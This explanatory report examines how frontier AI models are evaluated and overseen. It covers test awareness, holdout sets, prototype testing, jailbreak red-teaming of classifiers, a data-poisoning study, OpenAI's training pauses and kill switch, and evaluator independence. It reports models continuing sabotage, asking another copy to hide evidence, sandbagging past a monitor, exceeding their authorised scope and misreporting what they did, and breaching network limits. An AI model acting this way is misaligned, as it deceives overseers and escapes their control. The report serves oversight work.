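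Meta then compared the runs in which Muse Spark suspected a test with the rest. The model's behaviour differed significantly in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous abilities. On AbstentionBench, which includes questions that have no answer, it correctly declined to answer 82% of the time when it suspected a test and 57% otherwise. But it suspected a test in only 8.5% of runs, so its overall score of 59% was two points above its score in runs without suspicion.

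This comparison has limits that the o3 experiment avoided. Some questions may make a model suspicious and also be easier to answer correctly. On two of the internal tests, the model showed suspicion in only three runs, far too few to detect an effect. The model may also have been aware of the test in some runs where it didn't state any suspicion.

Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to its *Scheming research* page, which lists its findings by model. The model's outputs during testing often included remarks that it was probably in a test. Apollo therefore expected its existing tests to reveal little about alignment and wanted new experiments, which it did not have time to develop.

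Declining was probably better than publishing a clean result that might have reassured readers. But Apollo assessed GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark despite high rates of test awareness in both. Evaluators do not seem to have agreed on how much awareness makes a result worthless, so readers need the rate as well as the evaluator's conclusion.

In recent work, UK AISI placed Claude models in situations where someone had already begun to sabotage AI research and checked whether they would continue. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. The institute advised caution, partly because models are increasingly aware of being tested. That awareness is unlikely to explain the 7%, since a model that suspected a test would have had more reason to behave well. But the zero could mean either that Opus 4.7 is safer or that it is better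 at recognising tests.

More realistic tests should give more valid results. OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks with GPT-5.5, using simulated tools. To check the simulation, it showed a second model a real record and a simulated one and asked which was real. The second model chose correctly 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. This suggests that the simulation was convincing, although the tested model might notice differences that the second model missed.

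### What outsiders can check for themselves

Outsiders can do many of these checks without special help from a developer. Others depend on material that only the developer has, and the access levels described earlier largely determine which ones are possible:

| Question | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Does the score keep rising with a better harness or a larger budget? | Ordinary access and enough money |
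| Did the model refuse, cheat openly or meet a broken task? | Records of its outputs and actions during the test |
| Does it do worse on tasks it cannot have seen? | New or private tasks |
| Did it say in its reasoning that it suspected a test or meant to underperform? | Raw reasoning traces |
| Would it behave differently if it did not suspect a test? | A way to edit its reasoning or alter its activations |
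| Did it see the answers in training, or learn there to hide its intentions? | Training data and records of what the developer rewarded |
| Does it misbehave during staff use, and do monitors notice? | Internal logs and incident reports |

Since GPT-5, OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to reasoning traces, which are valuable but incomplete. When Scale AI tested Muse Spark in 979 scenarios that each offered a safe and a harmful way to do a task, the model's stated plans matched its actions only 55% of the time. Monitoring only the reasoning would have missed a quarter of the misbehaviour.

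METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows why internal records matter too. OpenAI told METR about incidents that occurred when staff used the model, including some in which it tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed, and reasoned that the company would probably also catch more dangerous behaviour, especially since it avoids penalising models for what they write in their reasoning. Such penalties could teach models to hide their intentions.

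However, METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved less, because they might have become safer or learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators can't tell which from a traditional pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the company's systems.

Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. It argues that evaluators who can see only a model's inputs and outputs should assume that the model's awareness of being tested always affects their results. Meta found an effect in 3 of 20 evaluations, which suggests that this assumption is too sweeping, and Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends. But the o3 experiment supports the narrower point that some tests require deeper access, because nobody could have done it without being able to edit the model's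 reasoning.

### Private tasks and second teams

The most useful check that outsiders can make alone is to keep some tasks secret. SecureBio has a holdout set of tasks that it never shares outside the organisation, and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on its other tasks. It gives developers only summary results, so they can't identify particular tasks and train for them. It also puts canary strings in its tests. These are pieces of text that should appear nowhere else, so a model that can reproduce one has probably seen the test in training.

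Suppose that a model scores 80% on 100 shared tasks and 60% on 100 holdout tasks of similar difficulty. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.063

The gap of 20 percentage points between the two sets is about three times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation and contamination becomes a serious possibility. With only 20 tasks in each set, the standard error would be about 14 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. A small holdout set can therefore miss contamination. Evaluators also need to assign tasks to the two sets at random, because otherwise the secret ones may be harder.

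Keeping test tasks secret prevents other researchers from inspecting them for faults. The secrecy is also imperfect, because evaluators who test a model on the developer's servers send the questions to those servers. SecureBio's terms forbid companies to train on any part of its tests, but an outsider would find it hard to prove that a company had done so.

A second team can catch mistakes that the first team made in its tasks or harness. Several groups tested GPT-5.5's cyber abilities before its release, and all found some improvement over earlier OpenAI models, but they differed on how much. Irregular, a security company, measured an average success rate of 26% on long attack scenarios, up from 9% for GPT-5.4. CAISI's experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3 Codex when they questioned the model by hand. UK AISI ranked it first on short tasks, but its lead was within the margin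 of error.

Because these teams used different tests, their agreement supports the broad conclusion that GPT-5.5 was better at cyberattacks, but it does not confirm any particular score. To confirm a score, a second team has to repeat the same test, and it may get a different result by chance. If GPT-5.5's true success rate on the 32-step attack is 10%, a team that makes ten new attempts has a 35% chance of seeing no successes (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Ten failures would therefore be weak evidence that the first team made a mistake.

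Repeating a test exactly also requires good records. The International Network advises evaluators to keep the model version, the code, every setting, and full logs of what the model and any automated grader did. A second team can then check the original runs for cheating or grading errors, even if it no longer has access to the model. If it does have access, it should also run the test with its own harness, because copying the first team's harness exactly would also copy any mistakes in it.

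## Testing prototypes before committing to training, staff use or release

Even a valid test result is of little use once a company has made the decision it bears on. Four decisions are especially hard to reverse. The first is starting a large training run, which uses months of computing and during which the model may misuse its tools or someone may steal a copy of it. The second is giving staff access to the model, which lets it work on real code and internal systems. The third is using it for research on its successor, which may pass a hidden flaw on to the next model. The fourth is release, which lets people outside the company use the model, and a company can't take back weights it has published.

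A company can test a prototype before it commits to training, staff use or release. A model prototype is a smaller version or an early checkpoint, which testers use to predict how the final model will behave. A safeguard prototype is a trial version of a filter, a monitor or a sealed training environment. Engineers can fit it to an existing model, let people attack it and rebuild it before the new model is ready.

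### When a test is worth running

A simple rule shows when a prototype is worth testing. Let *q* be the chance that the model or safeguard has a serious flaw, and *d* the chance that the test finds the flaw if it is there. Let *c* be the cost of the test, *R* the cost of an early repair, and *L* the loss if the flaw comes to light only after the commitment, including any harm done in the meantime.

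Without a test, the average cost is *q* × *L*. With one, the company always pays *c*, and then pays *R* if the test finds a flaw or *L* if the test misses it:

*c* + *q* × *d* × *R* + *q* × (1 − *d*) × *L*

This total is lower than *q* × *L* when

*q* × *d* × (*L* − *R*) > *c*

Suppose, for illustration, that *q* = 0.2, *L* = 100, *R* = 10 and *c* = 5. A test that catches 60% of flaws saves 0.2 × 0.6 × 90 = 10.8 on average, which is more than *c*, so it is worth running. If it catches only 25%, the average saving falls to 4.5, which is less than *c*. The test breaks even at a detection rate of about 28%.

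Timing matters because of the term *L* − *R*. Once the company has committed to training, staff use or release, it can no longer make the cheap repair, and a test can only limit further damage.

The rule makes tests look better than they are, because it leaves out two kinds of harm. A false alarm delays a sound model and leads to needless repairs. If it happens with probability *f* and costs *A*, the average loss is (1 − *q*) × *f* × *A*. False reassurance occurs when a flawed model passes and the company relaxes its other precautions, perhaps by cutting back on monitoring. If the flaw then costs an extra *H*, the average loss is *q* × (1 − *d*) × *H*. With *f* = 0.1, *A* = 20 and *H* = 50, the sums change a good deal:

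| | Test that catches 60% of flaws | Test that catches 25% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from early repairs | 10.8 | 4.5 |
| Loss from false alarms | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Loss from false reassurance | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| Value before paying for the test | 5.2 | −4.6 |

The better test now barely covers its cost of 5, and the weaker one does harm even if it is free. The harm comes mostly from the company dropping other precautions after a pass. With these numbers, passing the weaker test lowers the chance of a flaw only from 20% to 17%, and passing the better one lowers it to 10%. Neither is a good reason to drop those precautions. A company that keeps them all loses nothing to false reassurance, and even the weaker test is then worth running if it costs less than 2.9.

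Nobody knows *q* or *d* with any precision for a real frontier model. Developers can estimate *d* by planting known flaws and counting how many their testers find, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

### Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard tested in prototype

Anthropic tested a safeguard called Constitutional Classifiers, found it impractical and rebuilt it. The classifiers are separate AI models that check the main model's inputs or outputs and block harmful material. Anthropic trained them on large numbers of artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what to allow and what to forbid, for instance in chemistry.

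*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first trial. Anthropic guarded one of its Claude models with a prototype and offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get the model to answer ten forbidden questions with a single universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded.

However, the prototype also refused many harmless requests and took a lot of computing to run, so Anthropic could not use it in a product. The refusals also weaken the security result, because a filter that blocks many requests of all kinds will block many attacks too. The trial could not show whether a more permissive version would resist attacks as well.

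Anthropic then built that version. Of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, 4.4% succeeded against it, compared with 86% against the unprotected model. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, but the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration of the new, practical version to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Testers had not found a universal jailbreak for the earlier, impractical version, but fewer people had attacked it and the rules were different. Anthropic learned of the weakness about three months before it relied on the classifiers to protect Claude Opus 4, when they were still easy to repair.

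A newer design has replaced that version. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a low-compute check on the model's internal activations that screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which reads the request and the reply together. The system refuses about 0.05% of ordinary traffic and increases compute use by roughly 1%. In 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak.

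Misuse classifiers have to meet a higher standard as models improve. In November 2026, Anthropic was withholding some newer models from general release until its classifiers improved, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

### How far results carry over to the final model

Results from small models sometimes carry over well to larger ones, depending on what the testers measure. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted bad documents in the training data of models of different sizes to give them a hidden fault. About 250 documents were enough for both the smallest model and the largest, which had more than 20 times as many parameters and trained on more than 20 times as much data.

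A developer that tested only the smallest model would have correctly concluded that the attack works. But if it assumed that an attacker must corrupt a fixed share of the data, it would have expected an attack on the largest model to need more than 5,000 documents. The study also tested only a simple fault, and its largest model was far smaller than a frontier model.

Good behaviour seems to carry over less reliably, even between closely related models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse at this. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.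 Anyone who had treated GPT-6 Astra as a prototype for GPT-6.1 Astra would have wrongly expected the later model to stay within its scope at least as well.

The same model can also behave differently in different test settings. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra respected limits more than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but Mint reports that UK AISI found Astra more likely to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software the victim relies on) in simulations.

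A safeguard that works on one model may fail on the next. OpenAI's monitor, for example, caught far less of GPT-6 Astra's sandbagging than of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers who build and test a monitor on an older model therefore need to test it again on the new one, preferably at several checkpoints during training.

If a prototype fails a test, that is good evidence of a problem the full model may share, and it usually justifies stopping to investigate. Passing justifies only a limited next step, such as a somewhat larger training run or access for a few employees, followed by another test.

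### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI took roughly this approach in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

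OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested the new safeguards at smaller scale. It restarted the large run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

One of the new safeguards was a monitoring system for training and tests that involve tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough AI investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the staff responsible. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

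On September 20, just over three weeks after the restart, a research model in training found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI said the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which led to confusion about whether it should have stopped. A rehearsal with a staged alarm would probably have exposed this failure in the procedure for responding to alerts with little effort.

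OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models for the second time in three months. It resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*.

In November the company introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. According to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026), each job has its own identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once someone stops the job, the software generates nothing more for it. If Control Room breaks down, the software rejects every request. The check sits outside the research code, so a researcher's mistake in that code should not disable it.

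### Safety cases and the reviews between stages

Control Room also enforces a rule that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. Writing a safety case can expose a gap that a list of test scores would not show, such as a danger that no test covers.

OpenAI's guidelines from September 2026 suggest what such a case should contain for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sorts the technical precautions into three layers: avoiding rewards for cheating during training, confining the model so that it can't reach outside systems, and monitoring it so that someone can stop a run before it does harm. The developer should also limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and block further progress if the model exceeds that limit. To test the confinement, the guidelines recommend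 letting checkpoints from the training run try to break out, subject to a safety analysis.

An argument that relies on several layers depends on the assumption that they fail independently. Suppose that each of the three layers fails in 10% of dangerous situations. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1%. But a model that has learned to hide its intentions might get through alignment training and evade the monitor for the same reason. If those two always fail together, the figure rises to 1%. A reviewer of a safety case should therefore look for a single cause that could defeat more than one layer.

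The reviews between stages that OpenAI described in November cover staff use and release, which the September guidelines don't. The company relies on different precautions at each stage. During research, when it is least sure how a model will behave, it depends mainly on confinement and monitoring. Once employees give the model access to the internet and internal systems, safety depends less on confinement and more on the model's own behaviour. A model that was safe in a sealed environment may therefore not be ready for staff use, and reviewers have to consider the new setting as well as the earlier results.

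### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public case of a model that failed at the last of these stages. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026. In late September the company dropped the plan because of the problems with scope and honesty, as Rai reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI's November post confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

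The same training also had a benefit. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less prone to "laziness", or stopping before it had finished a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance persistence with staying within bounds. A company that measured only completed tasks would have counted GPT-6.1 as an improvement.

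This is fairly strong evidence that internal tests can stop a launch, since OpenAI gave up a planned product just before its developer conference. But OpenAI had already paid for the training. Testing earlier checkpoints for the same faults might have saved some of that cost, if the faults had appeared by then. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later.

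### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic delayed its next model at a much earlier stage. On November 30, 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wants to use the time to protect its weights better and improve alignment, partly by revising its training data. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others.

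Amodei said that no incident or specific concern had prompted the delay. The value of such a delay depends on what the company finds and fixes in the meantime. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic found and corrected more than 18,000 internal security problems, though the total doesn't show how many were serious.

The company is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Staff may still use the model for safety and security work if Anthropic has found it safe for internal use. The wait gives human researchers time to study a model before it influences its successor. But 14 days include only ten working days, half of what the EU code describes as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

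In WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls the six-week delay "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could therefore lose much of its lead over a rival in six weeks. The delay may have much less effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals don't have to wait.

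Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, but objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. It also notes that Anthropic had told investors in its October share filing about a delay of more than a month. The November announcement was therefore less new, but the filing makes the delay more believable because a false statement there carries legal risk.

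### Who can stop a launch

The Safety Advisory Group advises OpenAI's leaders, who make the decisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that oversees the company, and it can require changes or halt a release.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, and that its requests for more data had caused delays on other occasions. He reported no resistance from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that tracks OpenAI's compliance with the terms of its 2025 restructuring, finds this encouraging but points out that nobody has published when or why the committee acted. Kolter testified before OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so the delays he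 described don't include that one.

The campaign doubts that the committee can supervise OpenAI closely. Its members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that it has its own staff. As of September 2026, every foundation director the campaign listed except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The committee has relevant expertise. Its members include Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's testing centre, according to the introduction to Christiano's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). But a part-time committee still depends heavily on what the company's employees choose to tell it.

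Outsiders have much less power. The embedded evaluators at OpenAI can examine checkpoints and criticise what they find, but OpenAI decides whether to continue. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts this kind of access, which depends on company policy, with the stricter independence of bank examiners.

Under the value-of-testing rule, a company that considers only its own costs can skip a test that is worthwhile for everyone together. Suppose that a late flaw costs 100 in total, of which the company bears 40 and the public bears the rest. The test that catches 60% of flaws then saves the company 0.2 × 0.6 × 30 = 3.6, which is less than its price of 5, so the company will skip it even though it would save everyone together 10.8. An outside body that could insist on the test would correct this. However, a body that loses nothing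 from delay may be too ready to order tests and act on false alarms, so it would need clear standards and a way for companies to appeal.

Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block training, staff use or release when a model poses an unacceptable risk. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports compulsory tests and audits but argues that Amodei has not explained how to make them effective. A developer could satisfy a vague requirement with a report that changes nothing.

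State governments already have some indirect influence. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the safety committee's oversight role a condition of OpenAI's restructuring. California's AI safety law, SB 53, also exposes OpenAI to penalties if it breaks its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote partly to comply with the law. Not For Private Gain notes, however, that this framework largely covers models in outside use and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. OpenAI's broader promises about staff use and outside testing appear in its Preparedness Framework instead.

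In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The suit could lead to stricter oversight of later models, but it began about four months after the break-in.

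## Who pays outside evaluators and who controls what they publish

When six AI companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, no law required them to have outsiders evaluate their models, as NPR reported. An outside evaluation therefore begins with a private agreement that the developer can decline to sign.

An evaluator's independence depends on who selects it, who pays it, who sets the scope of its work, who can block or cut its report, and what other business it does with the developer. An evaluator can be more independent in some of these respects than in others. METR takes no money from AI companies, but OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing some of its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI has public funding, but it can test unreleased models only if developers choose to share them.

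### Who selects the evaluator and sets the scope

Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times the decision caused concern in the British government and at the institute. The institute had previously found flaws in Anthropic's safeguards, but this did not entitle it to access to the next model.

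A developer that chooses its evaluators can influence them without requesting edits. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". An evaluator that expects to need access to the next model has a reason to be careful about how it describes the current one.

An evaluation can cover less than a reader would guess from the evaluator's name. METR's September 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 covered whether the model could speed up AI research. According to Tom's Guide, METR said in its summary that it had not assessed the model's alignment.

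Outside groups reviewed separate chapters of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. SecureBio reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. METR's *Updates* lists separate METR reviews, published in October and November, of the chapters on misalignment and on automated research. Dividing the work this way lets people who know the subject review each chapter, but a risk that falls between two chapters may get no outside attention.

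### Money and other ties

METR relies on donations from foundations and individuals. It also gets money from UK AISI and a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

METR still depends on the companies in other ways. They give it free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive, and access to models that nobody else can study. NPR quotes METR's disclosure that these benefits incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees.

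Such ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. Excluding all of them would leave few competent evaluators. Disclosing the ties is a weaker remedy, but it at least lets readers take them into account.

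SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments without funding, and it states in each public report which applies. It never accepts money that depends on the result. This removes the most direct financial incentive to report favorable findings, but an evaluator may still want to please a company that could hire it again.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes several ways this hope can bias an evaluator. It may come to rely on repeat work from one company, or its staff may later take jobs there. Staff who came from an AI company may still own shares they can't yet sell. The article's main warning is the case of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees. Enron's collapse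 in the early 2000s wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator raises a similar concern. In September 2026 the company chose Accenture, which it will pay directly, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, to lead the work. Anthropic promised its embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so that they could observe training and speak to staff. It is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

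Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025, and Accenture helps promote Anthropic's tools to other businesses. When NPR asked about the possible conflict of interest, Accenture pointed to the companies' press releases, which did not address it, and Anthropic did not respond.

A group of evaluators objected to this kind of arrangement in an open letter the same month. They argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess, and called for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. According to Reuters, more than 200 researchers signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

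A reasonable argument for using a firm like Accenture is that thorough work inside a developer takes a lot of people, and a large consultancy can supply them more easily than a small non-profit can. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. However, Accenture's other business with Anthropic may matter more than the evaluation fee. Even if Anthropic paid a fixed fee in advance, Accenture would still have a reason to avoid harming sales of a product it helps to promote. This doesn't show that Faculty has softened a finding, but it is a reason to want evidence that it hasn't.

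Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says that evaluators should be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and receiving no funding from it. Accenture would not meet that standard, but METR would, and it received the fullest access a month later.

### What OpenAI could remove from METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

Control over what evaluators publish can matter as much as who pays them. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

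METR explained in a footnote that it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and would not judge the conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review, and it could freely publish anything that depended only on public information. But OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing a conclusion about risk that rested on private information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

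The distinction between public and private information offers only limited reassurance, because METR based its judgement of the risk partly on benchmark scores and incident reports that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI could have blocked METR from publishing a more alarming conclusion drawn from the same material. METR says this did not happen, and its decision to disclose the terms makes that easier to believe.

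Under Anthropic's terms for Opus 5.5, METR worked without payment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had already tried a stronger arrangement with four companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw written reasoning, and answered questions about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

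METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which parts of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on the industry as a whole. The review covered companies over a period instead of individual models before launch, and METR designed it so that evaluators could repeat it at intervals.

METR assessed whether the agents could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (which harmful actions the agents were capable of), motive (whether they might attempt them), and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the company's safeguards). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to find it and shut it down. It expected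 this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, but any company could leave the pilot for any reason before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not announce its departure. Companies could also redact or anonymise their own non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that several interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

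If companies can withdraw without readers being told, a report could be biased even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose ten companies join such a review and three have a serious problem. If two of those three withdraw, readers see one company with a problem out of eight, or 12.5%, when the rate among all that joined was 30%. Nothing in METR's report suggests that a fifth company took part and left, but under these rules readers couldn't tell if one had.

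METR's wish to keep good relations with the companies also affected the text. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capability or safety, although customers or regulators might well want them. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

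METR stands by its conclusions. Its main finding, that a company's own agents could plausibly run without the company's knowledge, is unflattering, which gives some support to METR's claim of independence. But the finding applies to the four companies together, so none of them had to answer for it alone.

### The October talks over editorial control

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September 2026 that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Reuters reported in October that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over publication. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on October 5. By October 8, according to one person, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have shifted.

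The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets but, in such a small field, make it harder for one team to compare companies.

Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not seek approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

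Both replies leave room for dispute, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. A model's internal design, for instance, can affect whether anyone can monitor its reasoning. Reuters also saw an existing contract that lets a developer refuse consent to publish confidential information. What evaluators can publish therefore depends largely on who decides what counts as confidential.

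The Hugging Face investigation shows how a company can influence an outside report without having a veto. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but made three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

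They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also acknowledged that not wanting to deter other companies from inviting investigators after a serious incident had influenced their drafting and their approach to redactions. This concern is sensible, but it means that investigators may soften a report because companies can refuse future investigations.

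### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic published more definite terms in mid-October. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. Those in the third have similar publication rights and nearly the same access as an employee.

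Six METR employees received third-tier access, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld material.

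These terms can be set beside the earlier ones:

| Arrangement | Can the developer stop publication? | What can it remove? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | No, but a company could withdraw silently first | Its own non-public information, often without a note to readers |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Yes, where a conclusion depends on non-public information | Legally, anything that depends on such information; by informal understanding, only confidential material |
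| First tier at Anthropic, including SecureBio | Yes | Approval covers the whole report |
| Second tier at Anthropic | No | Redactions, which the evaluator may dispute in public |
| Third tier at Anthropic, METR only | No | Material in narrow categories, such as customer data and architecture; METR may dispute this in public |

The right to dispute a redaction in public is an improvement, because a company that removes something embarrassing now risks METR calling the removal unjustified. Readers still can't judge who is right without seeing the missing passage, but frequent disputes would be informative.

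UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. The working conditions may well be similar, but bank examiners get their authority from the regulator, so a bank can't dismiss them or decide which of them get the top tier of access.

The tiers also reward evaluators for building a good relationship with the company. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after its review of the August risk report. Trusting a proven partner with more secrets may be sensible, but SecureBio now stands to gain if Anthropic likes its review, which Anthropic can also block.

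### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

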